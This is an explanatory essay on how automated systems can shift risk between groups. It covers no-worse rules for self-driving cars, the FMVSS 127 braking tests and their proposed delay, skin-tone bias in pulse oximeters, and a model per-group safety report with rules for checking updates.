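In *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, the European expert group gave pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and vehicle passengers as examples of the categories of road users that should not be worse off. The requirement applies to each new model and each update, so a company can't use its safer versions to make up for a dangerous one. Cleaner air or shorter traffic jams can't make up for extra injuries either.

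Another recommendation goes further and calls for reducing existing inequalities. Researchers would identify the road users who suffer the most harm relative to the time they spend on the road, and manufacturers would adjust their cars to reduce the largest disparities. Policymakers might, for instance, require cars to behave differently around some vulnerable road users. The group left the question of whether such measures would be acceptable to the public to research and debate.

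None of the three systems meets this second recommendation. B leaves the risk to pedestrians at night, relative to car occupants, the same as it is today. C raises that relative risk to about 1.7 times today's level, and A raises it to 2.5 times. A system with 54, 16 and 10 injuries would have the same total as B but would reduce the disparity.

### The case for judging by the total

Strict rules can delay systems that would save lives. In 2017, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American policy research organisation, tried to estimate how many deaths such a delay could cause with automated cars. Their report, *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, compared 500 scenarios for how the cars might arrive, spread and improve. One policy allowed them on the road once they were 10% safer than the average American driver, while the alternatives waited until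 they were 75% or 90% safer.

The 10% policy saved more lives over 15 years in nearly all the conditions the researchers tried, and over 30 years in all of them. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports a difference of thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30.

Most of that gain can't come from the 10% safety improvement itself. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* cites 35,200 US road deaths in a year. If every car became 10% safer overnight, that would save about 3,500 lives a year, or 106,000 over 30 years. To save several hundred thousand, the cars have to improve considerably after release, and sooner than they would have otherwise. The larger estimate therefore depends on the assumption that early use speeds up improvement.

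How bad a risk transfer is also depends on whether the system improves with use. Suppose system A's injuries to pedestrians at night fell from 25 in its first year of service to 23, 21 and then 19 in the next three. Those pedestrians would suffer 9 extra injuries over the first three years and would then be safer than today. Koopman and Widen object that this puts present road users at risk for the benefit of future ones, which they call ethically controversial. The objection is stronger if the promised improvement is uncertain, since the extra injuries come first.

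Delay also increases the number of other people injured for each person spared in the protected group. Suppose A is ready now and C needs another year of work. Over ten years, A would injure 250 pedestrians at night and 450 other people. Keeping today's drivers for a year and then using C would injure 200 pedestrians at night and 566 other people. Compared with using A, waiting for C would add 2.3 other injuries for each pedestrian spared at night. That ratio would be 1.8 if both systems were ready now and 2.8 if C needed two more years.

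One person can also belong to several groups. Someone who drives to work and walks home from the pub at night is safer under A in the car and less safe on foot. If the rest of her risk comes from riding in cars, A makes her worse off overall only if night walking accounts for more than two thirds of her present risk. If most people travel in much the same way, A lowers nearly everyone's risk, and the "transfer" is between each person's driving and walking. Koopman's example of affluent passengers and poorer pedestrians assumes instead that the two groups are different people. Which assumption is closer to the truth will vary between cities, and a travel survey could settle it.

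#### Problems with a no-worse rule

A strict no-worse rule can exclude a system that offers a large gain because of a small loss. For example, a system D might injure 10 occupants, 5 pedestrians by day and 21 at night. Its total of 36 is about half that of any other system, but the rule excludes it because of one extra injury at night. The city would have to choose C, which would cause 38 more injuries a year than D.

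The result also depends on how finely the groups are divided. If pedestrians are a single category, as in the expert group's examples, today's drivers injure 40 of them and so does A (15 + 25). A then passes the rule and has the lowest total harm, although the rule excluded it when day and night were separate. A finer division can exclude C as well. If its 20 injuries at night were 8 on lit roads and 12 on unlit ones, compared with 10 and 10 today, C would fail. With enough groups, every system fails, because any change in how cars drive will put somebody at greater risk.

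Developers can also satisfy the rule in ways that increase total injuries. The company behind A might bring night injuries back down to 20 by making the car brake at every shadow. If other drivers then ran into it and injuries to occupants rose from 30 to 50, the new version would injure 15 more people than A and still pass, because no group would be worse off than today.

Rules about gaps between groups are even easier to abuse. The company could close the gap between day and night without making anyone safer, by worsening A's daytime detection until A injured 25 pedestrians by day and 25 by night. The expert group's recommendations prevent this when applied together, because 25 injuries by day would exceed today's 20.

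### Limits with a tolerance

Most of these problems are reasons to soften a no-worse rule. Koopman's version is already softer because it rules out only a "substantive" increase in risk to an identifiable group. A 10% tolerance would admit system D, which increases nighttime injuries by 5%, but still exclude system A, which increases them by 25%.

Koopman bases his approach on satisficing, an idea from the economist Herbert Simon, in which a decision-maker sets a threshold for each thing that matters and accepts an option that meets them all. A person needs both air and water, and extra air doesn't make up for a lack of water. In the same way, he argues, fewer occupant deaths shouldn't justify endangering pedestrians. Once a system meets every threshold, he sees no reason to hold it back until it is perfect.

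The thresholds he presents as an alternative to weights still require a choice. Someone has to pick 10% instead of 5% or 25%, and in the city a tolerance of 25% would let A pass. But thresholds do let people argue about the decision group by group. Pedestrians can more easily object to a limit on their own extra risk than to a weight in a formula.

Limits on the risk to each group can't replace a limit on total risk either. Koopman imagines a city where every car drives like an average 18-year-old. There would be more crashes, but the extra harm might not form a pattern that a regulator could identify as a defect. He therefore keeps positive risk balance as one of his thresholds.

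A tolerance needs a fixed baseline. If each update could be 10% worse for a group than the previous version, the fifth update could be 61% worse for that group than the original. The expert group avoids this by comparing every update with conventional driving.

Enforcing a tolerance also takes data. With today's drivers, chance alone would produce 25 or more injuries to pedestrians at night in about one year out of six, so a single bad year would prove little about A. The city would need nearly seven years of results for an 80% chance of detecting the increase, even if it knew today's rate exactly. If A can operate until the city can show that it is worse, pedestrians at night will bear the risk for most of that time. If the company has to prove beforehand that no small group is worse off, it may never be able to, even for a good system. Track tests in the dark are a reasonable compromise,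 because they can reveal a large weakness before anyone is hurt.

A city also has options besides accepting or refusing a system. It could use A only by day while engineers finish C. If half of A's benefit to occupants came from daytime driving, yearly injuries would be 45 + 15 + 20 = 80, and no group would be worse off. Waiting a year for C would then mean 10 more injuries than using A at all hours, rather than 30 more. The city could also improve the roads. If better street lighting brought A's injuries at night back to 20, the total would be 65, lower than for A, B or C alone, and the conflict between the rules would mostly disappear.

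### What people say they would accept

Surveys could help set the weights, but the two reviewed in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles* (Goodall, 2021) are about how safe automated cars should be overall, not how to divide the remaining risk between occupants and pedestrians.

Liu and colleagues asked 499 residents of Tianjin, China, what death rates they would accept. Half would accept 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles for human-driven cars, but only 0.028 for automated ones. Respondents seem to treat a death caused by an automated car as about seven times as bad as one caused by a human-driven car. The researchers classed automated cars as tolerable if they were 75% to 80% safer than human-driven ones, and as broadly acceptable if they were 99% safer. By that standard the city would reject A, B and C, since even A lowers harm by only 30%.

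These numbers are not very reliable. The survey gave people US death rates that were about a quarter of the real level, which may have lowered their answers. It is also hard to have a considered opinion about the difference between 0.20 and 0.028 deaths per 100 million miles.

To avoid small numbers, Nees asked 504 people online to place themselves and an automated car among all drivers, from the least safe to the safest. The median respondent rated themselves safer than 74% of drivers and wanted the car to be 8.7 percentage points higher. Many respondents must be wrong, since 81% rated themselves safer than the median driver, but it is still reasonable to want a car that drives as well as a careful person.

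Police records can't supply a crash rate for careful drivers, but Goodall estimated one from a study that used in-car cameras and sensors to record more than 3,500 American drivers over 30 million miles. The rate across all driving was 20.2 crashes per million miles, including very minor ones. For people who were sober, rested, attentive and cautious it was about 13.5, and with a child in the back seat it was 6.7.

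A car 10% safer than average, as in Kalra and Groves's early policy, would have 18.2 crashes per million miles. That is 35% more than a careful driver and 2.7 times the rate of someone with a child in the back. People driving with children presumably crash less partly because of where and when they drive. Even so, parents who switched to such a car could put their children at greater risk while national totals improved. They could avoid this by continuing to drive themselves, if they were told about the risk. Pedestrians can't choose which cars they meet, which is a good reason to set stricter limits on risk to them than on risk to occupants.

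### Weighing each road user's risk in a single manoeuvre

The same choice of weights arises whenever a car's software plans a manoeuvre. Planning software usually considers risk only from the car's own position. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) defined risk as the expected severity of a collision and calculated it separately from each road user's position. The results can differ because a crash may hurt one party more than another, and because one driver may have a clear view of a vehicle whose driver can't easily see him.

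The researchers compared three planners in 683 simulated scenarios, mostly at T-junctions, with some merges and highway driving. An egoistic planner minimised the car's own risk, an altruistic planner minimised everyone else's, and a collective planner minimised the average of the two. All three were also designed to make progress along the route. In one left turn across traffic, the car went first under the egoistic planner and waited under the other two.

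Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic planner, which ignored the car's risk, had the highest overall risk. It put the car in much more danger without consistently making others much safer than the collective planner. In these simulations, a moderate weight on other people's safety achieved most of the available benefit.

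The percentages aren't forecasts of injuries, because the simulated road users never reacted to the car and the researchers chose by hand how well others could predict its movements. The scenarios also provide little evidence about pedestrians in the dark. To protect strangers, the car takes on 8% more risk than a car that considers only its own safety. A passenger might object to this but could still be safer than with a human driver, and the expert group's rule would then allow the extra risk.

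## Setting requirements and reporting results by group and condition

If a regulator wants a separate limit for each group or condition, engineers need to be able to test those limits. A testable requirement specifies the group and condition, the measure, the limit, and how much evidence is needed to pass. The US standard for automatic braking is a good model because it specifies nearly all of these, although its regulator now wants to delay it.

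### Separate braking tests for day and night

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes US vehicle safety standards. In May 2024 it adopted Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which requires automatic braking for other vehicles and for pedestrians on nearly all new vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. NHTSA explains in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* that it tests in the dark as well as by day because 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

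The pedestrian tests start at 10 km/h and run up to these speeds:

| Dummy | Daylight | Dark, on low beams and again on high beams |
|---|---|---|
| Adult walking across from the right | 60 km/h (37 mph) | 60 km/h |
| Adult running across from the left | 60 km/h | No test |
| Child running out from behind parked cars | 50 km/h (31 mph) | No test |
| Adult standing in the road | 55 km/h (34 mph) | 55 km/h |
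| Adult walking along the road, away from the car | 65 km/h (40 mph) | 65 km/h |

In the dark tests, ambient light is at most 0.2 lux, so the car relies on its own headlights. A strong result with street lighting or high beams can't make up for a weak one with low beams.

The car passes a test only if it doesn't touch the dummy. Manufacturers asked for a rule that would pass a car that succeeded in, for example, five runs out of seven, but NHTSA (2024) refused. Under that rule, a car that hits the dummy in 30% of runs would pass about 65% of the time. The manufacturers still have a point about chance, because a car that hits the dummy in only 1% of runs has a 10% chance of at least one failure in ten runs. They therefore have to build cars that are considerably better than the test seems to require.

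NHTSA also runs two tests in which the car must not brake hard for a harmless object. Without them, a manufacturer could pass the pedestrian tests with a car that brakes at everything.

The most worrying gap in FMVSS 127 is that its dark tests include no children. The detectors that Li and colleagues studied missed 63% of children at night, and a car could comply with the standard without anyone having checked whether it does any better. The other gap is that pedestrian braking has to work only below 73 km/h (45 mph). In 2019, 47% of the pedestrians killed by the fronts of cars and light trucks died on roads with speed limits of 45 mph or more.

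### The proposed delay

FMVSS 127 gives large manufacturers until 1 September 2029 to comply and small ones until 2030. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving these dates to 2031 and 2032. The public has 60 days from the proposal's publication in the Federal Register to comment. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (2026), by the law firm Nelson Mullins, the 2029 date stands unless NHTSA adopts the change, and a court challenge to the standard is on hold.

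NHTSA's main reason for the two-year delay is that cars aren't ready. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* reports that 2025 models struggled in preliminary tests to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. The agency also wants more evidence on cars that brake for no reason. *NHTSA*, a report in the trucking magazine Land Line, quotes a further concern from the notice that manufacturers, who certify their own vehicles, can't sell a model they can't certify.

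Two years earlier NHTSA had rejected much the same argument. The manufacturers' trade group pointed out that only one car in the agency's 2023 tests with a vehicle ahead had avoided contact at every speed and in every scenario, and even that car hadn't done so on every run. NHTSA replied that this car cost less than the average new car and hadn't been designed to meet the standard, and that a standard may force manufacturers to develop new technology. It also cited IIHS tests at 70 km/h, in which the share of cars that avoided a stationary vehicle in every run rose from 10% to 56% in one model year. That is fast progress, but a car is much easier to detect than a pedestrian on an unlit road.

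The *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) from Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a road safety coalition, calls the extension an unnecessary delay, since the industry already had more than five years to comply and 90% of new cars have some form of automatic braking. The second argument is weak because the dispute is about how well the technology works. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) confirms only that manufacturers now fit it to nearly all vehicles up to 10,000 pounds. In AAA's night tests, cars avoided the dummy in 60% of runs at 25 mph, while the standard requires them to avoid it every time at up to 40 mph.

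Delaying the standard still means more deaths and injuries. NHTSA estimated that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent about 24,000 injuries a year. If no car met it during the two extra years, over 700 more people would die. The actual number should be lower because many cars will comply early, and lower still if NHTSA overestimated what the cars can do.

A better compromise might be to delay only the tests that cars fail. NHTSA's 2023 draft gave manufacturers three years to meet most of the pedestrian requirements and a fourth year for those in the dark. The agency dropped this staging from the final rule because it thought giving everyone five years made it unnecessary. If cars are now failing the high-speed and low-light tests, NHTSA could keep the 2029 deadline for daytime tests at moderate speeds and move the rest to 2031. Until then, publishing each model's results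 in the dark tests would at least help buyers choose.

### Ratings for new cars

NHTSA also runs the New Car Assessment Program, which rates cars for buyers but doesn't decide whether a manufacturer can sell them. The agency has added pedestrian braking to the program, with separate check marks for day and night. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) postponed the start from the 2026 to the 2027 model year, although 2026 models that passed could get credit early.

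Manufacturers complained that a check mark doesn't tell buyers how much better one car is than another. NHTSA agreed that comparative ratings would be useful but argued that check marks work. About 6% of vehicles met its criteria for collision warnings when it added them in 2011, and 92% did in 2023. Pedestrian braking may not spread as quickly because, as the agency observed in its 2024 rule, it protects someone other than the buyer.

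In September 2026, NHTSA published its first ratings for what happens when a car hits a pedestrian. According to Abraham's *Automakers Are Facing A New Kind Of Federal Safety Test* (2026), testers fire dummy heads at the hood and windshield area, and strike the hood's edge with a dummy upper leg and the bumper with a whole lower limb. Using both child and adult heads matters because a child's head lands on a different part of the car. A total of 102 models from 10 manufacturers met the criteria, but calculating a pass rate would also require the number of models tested.

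These ratings and the braking tests measure different parts of a pedestrian's risk. Braking reduces the chance of a collision and a softer hood reduces the harm from one, so a buyer should look for both.

### Pulse oximeters: replacing an average requirement

A pulse oximeter, usually clipped to a finger, estimates how much oxygen the blood carries by shining red and infrared light through the skin. Melanin also absorbs some of that light. A reading that is too high can lead a doctor to withhold oxygen from someone who needs it.

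*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings with blood samples taken from hospital patients at about the same time. It reports how often the true saturation was below 88% when the oximeter read 92% to 96%, a range most doctors would find acceptable.

| Patients | Black patients | White patients | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan hospital | 88 of 749 (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 (3.6%) | 3.3 |
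| Many US hospitals | 160 of 939 (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 (6.2%) | 2.7 |

Later studies confirmed the direction of the gap but found smaller ratios. Wong and colleagues (2021) studied nearly 88,000 patients and found hidden low oxygen in 6.8% of Black patients and 4.9% of white patients. Fawzy and colleagues (2022) found it in 28.5% of Black and 17.2% of white patients with COVID-19. The studies defined the problem differently and included patients with different degrees of illness, so their rates aren't comparable. These studies and the earlier one all used recorded race, which is a rough substitute for skin tone and probably blurs the effect.

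#### How an unsafe device could pass

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judged these devices by their overall accuracy. Its 2013 guidance asked for a study of at least ten healthy adults, of whom at least two, or 15% if that was more, had dark skin. The measure was the root-mean-square error over all the readings:

A = √[ Σ (S_i − R_i)² / n ]

where S_i is the oximeter's reading, R_i the saturation of the blood sample and n the number of pairs. For a finger clip, A had to be 3 percentage points or less.

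This measure, A, can hide a dangerous device. Suppose an oximeter's errors average zero on lighter skin, with a standard deviation of 2 points. On darker skin it reads 2 points too high on average, with the same spread. The mean squared error is 4 for lighter skin and 2² + 2² = 8 for darker skin. If 15% of readings come from people with darker skin, A = √(0.85 × 4 + 0.15 × 8) = 2.1, and the device passes comfortably.

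Averaging over everyone is only part of the problem, because the device would also pass if tested on darker skin alone, with A = √8 = 2.8. Squaring the errors removes their sign, so a reading that is too high counts the same as one that is too low, although only the high reading hides an emergency. If errors follow a normal distribution, a patient whose true saturation is 87% would have a 0.6% chance of a reading of 92% or more with lighter skin and a 6.7% chance with darker skin. Applying the old limit to each group would not have caught this difference, so the measure itself had to change.

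#### The 2025 draft

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance that would change both who is tested and how their skin colour is measured. It recommends a study of at least 150 people, with at least a quarter from each of three bands (1 to 4, 5 to 7 and 8 to 10) of the Monk scale, a set of ten skin tones. Researchers would also measure skin colour with an instrument, so the measurement doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of a shade.

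The draft keeps a limit on overall error and adds a limit on the difference in average error between skin tones. The difference should be no more than 1.5 points when true saturation is above 85%, and no more than 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%. The invented oximeter, with its 2-point difference, would fail above 85%, where clinicians make most treatment decisions.

Draft guidance is not binding, and the final version may differ, so a manufacturer planning a study should check whether the FDA has finalised it. Devices already in hospitals passed under the older criterion. A hospital can compare its own oximeter readings with blood sample results, broken down by skin tone, without waiting for a regulator.

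### General legal duties

Laws that cover many kinds of system can't list a test for every condition, so they tend to impose broader duties. The European Union's AI Act does this for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that help select job applicants. Developers must use data that suit the people the system is meant for. They must also report accuracy both overall and for specific groups in the technical documentation, and describe performance for those groups in the instructions "when appropriate".

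These duties do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law in force since July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The Act leaves cars mostly to the separate law on vehicle approval.

The Act requires developers to measure and disclose, but it doesn't limit the gap between groups. A developer could report an error rate of 5% for one group and 15% for another and still meet the reporting duty, though it would have to defend the gap under the Act's risk management requirements and discrimination law. The developer also has a lot of influence over which groups count as relevant. FMVSS 127, by contrast, sets strict limits, but only for the situations its tests cover.

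The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a general safety standard for self-driving cars. It requires the government to publish a Statement of Safety Principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads should be safer with them than without them. In June 2025, ministers asked for evidence on what the principles should contain, and they planned to have the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027.

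Neither aim mentions groups. The comparison with roads as a whole uses totals, so a system that injured more pedestrians at night could still meet it, as system A did in the invented city. The comparison with a careful driver is more promising because it could apply to each situation. A careful driver slows down on an unlit road, so a car that doesn't is arguably failing the standard there, whatever its record by day. The principles would be stronger if they required this comparison separately for each main condition and each kind of road user.

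### A model report

A report by group should let a reader check the decision as well as the numbers. The invented example below covers one year of a driverless taxi service. Events are crashes that injured someone, and rates are per million miles, except in the last row, which comes from staged tests. The intervals do not include uncertainty in the benchmark.

| Group and condition | Exposure | Events | Rate | 95% interval | Benchmark | Decision |
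|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50 million miles | 34 | 0.68 | 0.47 to 0.95 | 2.10 | None from this row alone |
| Vehicle occupants | 50 million miles | 20 | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.62 | 1.50 | Continue |
| Cyclists | 50 million miles | 2 | 0.04 | 0.005 to 0.14 | 0.20 | Continue |
| Pedestrians, daylight | 35 million miles | 4 | 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.29 | 0.30 | Continue |
| Pedestrians, dark, street lights | 13 million miles | 3 | 0.23 | 0.05 to 0.67 | 0.60 | Continue, add track tests |
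| Pedestrians, dark, no street lights | 2 million miles | 5 | 2.50 | 0.81 to 5.83 | 0.75 | Stop using these roads |
| Wheelchair users, dark, staged runs | 120 runs | 0 | 0% | 0% to 3.0% | 1% limit | Run about 250 more |

The company wrote down its decision rule before the year began. The company continues use if the whole interval is below the benchmark, restricts use if the whole interval is above it, and collects more evidence if the interval includes it.

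Overall, the service has 68% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would. It had 12 crashes with pedestrians, compared with about 20 expected for human drivers. But on unlit roads it had 5 pedestrian crashes, compared with 1.5 expected for human drivers.

Five crashes are not much evidence. If the service were exactly as safe as human drivers on unlit roads, it would still have five or more crashes there about 2% of the time. With five groups on public roads, the chance that at least one would look this bad is about 9%, so the result would not be significant after the correction for multiple tests described earlier. The company should probably stop driving on unlit roads anyway, because they make up only 4% of its miles and a mistaken pause would do much less harm than continuing if the problem is real. A regulator should ask for stronger proof than these numbers before fining the company.

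The wheelchair row shows the opposite problem. There were no failures, but 120 runs are too few to rule out a failure rate of 3%. The company needs about 370 runs without a failure to bring the upper bound down to 1%.

Below the table, the company should state the software version, how it defines an injury, where the mileage and each benchmark come from, and which groups it did not measure. For a chatbot, exposure might be the number of conversations with people in crisis in each language, and the events might be poor answers in those conversations. Most of these measures have no human benchmark, so the company usually has to compare the chatbot with its previous version.

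### When an update helps the average and harms one group

These numbers describe one version of the software. In NHTSA's ratings, a 2026 result carries over to the 2027 model only if no hardware or software change has affected test performance. Driverless cars and chatbots may get new software every few weeks, so developers need a faster check than a yearly report.

The easiest check is for the developer to run the old and new versions on the same recorded scenes before release and look at the cases where they disagree. The invented detector from earlier missed 502 of 10,000 pedestrians, including 25 of 100 children in the dark. An update misses only 400 pedestrians overall but 35 of those children. Comparing 25% with 35% as if they came from separate samples is inconclusive, since a gap that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time.

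The same 100 children give much clearer evidence when the developer pairs each child's results from the two versions. Suppose both versions miss 21 of the children, the new version finds 4 that the old one missed, and it misses 14 that the old one found. If the update made no real difference to these children, the 18 changes would split about evenly between better and worse, and a split at least as lopsided as 14 to 4 would happen only 3% of the time. The developer would then need to fix the update or hold it back, even though the average improved by a fifth.

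Recorded scenes can't show every effect of an update, because a car that brakes later changes what happens next. The developer can therefore send the update to part of the fleet first and compare those cars with the rest on the same streets during the same weeks. This also keeps changes in the mix of driving, such as more driving in the dark in winter, from distorting the comparison.

Injuries are too rare to show quickly whether an update has made the cars less safe. The taxi service has 3 injury crashes a year involving pedestrians on lit roads at night. If an update doubled that rate, the company would need nearly three years of data to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Late braking is far more common. If the cars brake late in 1 of every 1,000 encounters with pedestrians at night, and have 20,000 such encounters a week, the company could detect a doubling within days. The company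 should first use older data to check that late braking predicts injuries.

Frequent checks make false alarms more likely. A company that tests one group every week at the 5% significance level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Testing at the 0.1% level cuts that chance to about 5%, and the company would still notice a doubling of late braking in about a week.

#### What should trigger a restriction

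The company should agree its triggers with the regulator before release, when nobody knows which group will do badly. Otherwise it's easy to find reasons why a particular bad result doesn't count. A workable set might be:

| Evidence | Action |
|---|---|
| Before release, the new version does significantly worse on any listed group | Don't release it |
| Late braking for any group passes the weekly threshold | Stop the rollout and return those cars to the old version |
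| One serious injury in which the car detected the person late | Restrict the condition while engineers reproduce the failure |
| The interval for a group's injuries is entirely above the benchmark | Restrict the condition until new tests are passed |

One serious injury can reveal a fault that engineers can reproduce on a track. Reproducing the fault shows that something is wrong, even though a single injury can't establish a rate.

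Restrictions usually have to apply to conditions, even when a particular group suffers the harm. A taxi can't avoid encountering children, but it can drive more slowly after dark or stay off unlit roads. A chatbot company has more freedom because it can keep the old version for conversations in Japanese and use the new one for other languages. Doctors using a pulse oximeter can base more decisions about the affected patients on blood samples.

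Going back to the old version everywhere is sometimes worse than keeping the update. If the update prevents 20 injuries a year among adults but causes 2 among children in the dark, reversing it would allow those 20 injuries to happen again. Lowering speeds at night, or using the old software only after dark, might prevent the 2 injuries and keep most of the benefit. Going back everywhere is better when engineers don't yet know what went wrong, because the same fault could affect groups that nobody has measured.

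Lifting a restriction requires new evidence. Once the taxis stop using unlit roads, their injury count there falls to zero whether or not the fault is fixed. The company has to show that the fault is gone, using track tests or runs with a safety driver on board, and these should include the groups the taxis failed before.

Somebody also has to look at the data. Sjoding and colleagues used 2014 and 2015 records from many US hospitals. The gap between Black and white patients was already in those records five years before the paper appeared, and any hospital with enough paired readings could have looked for it.
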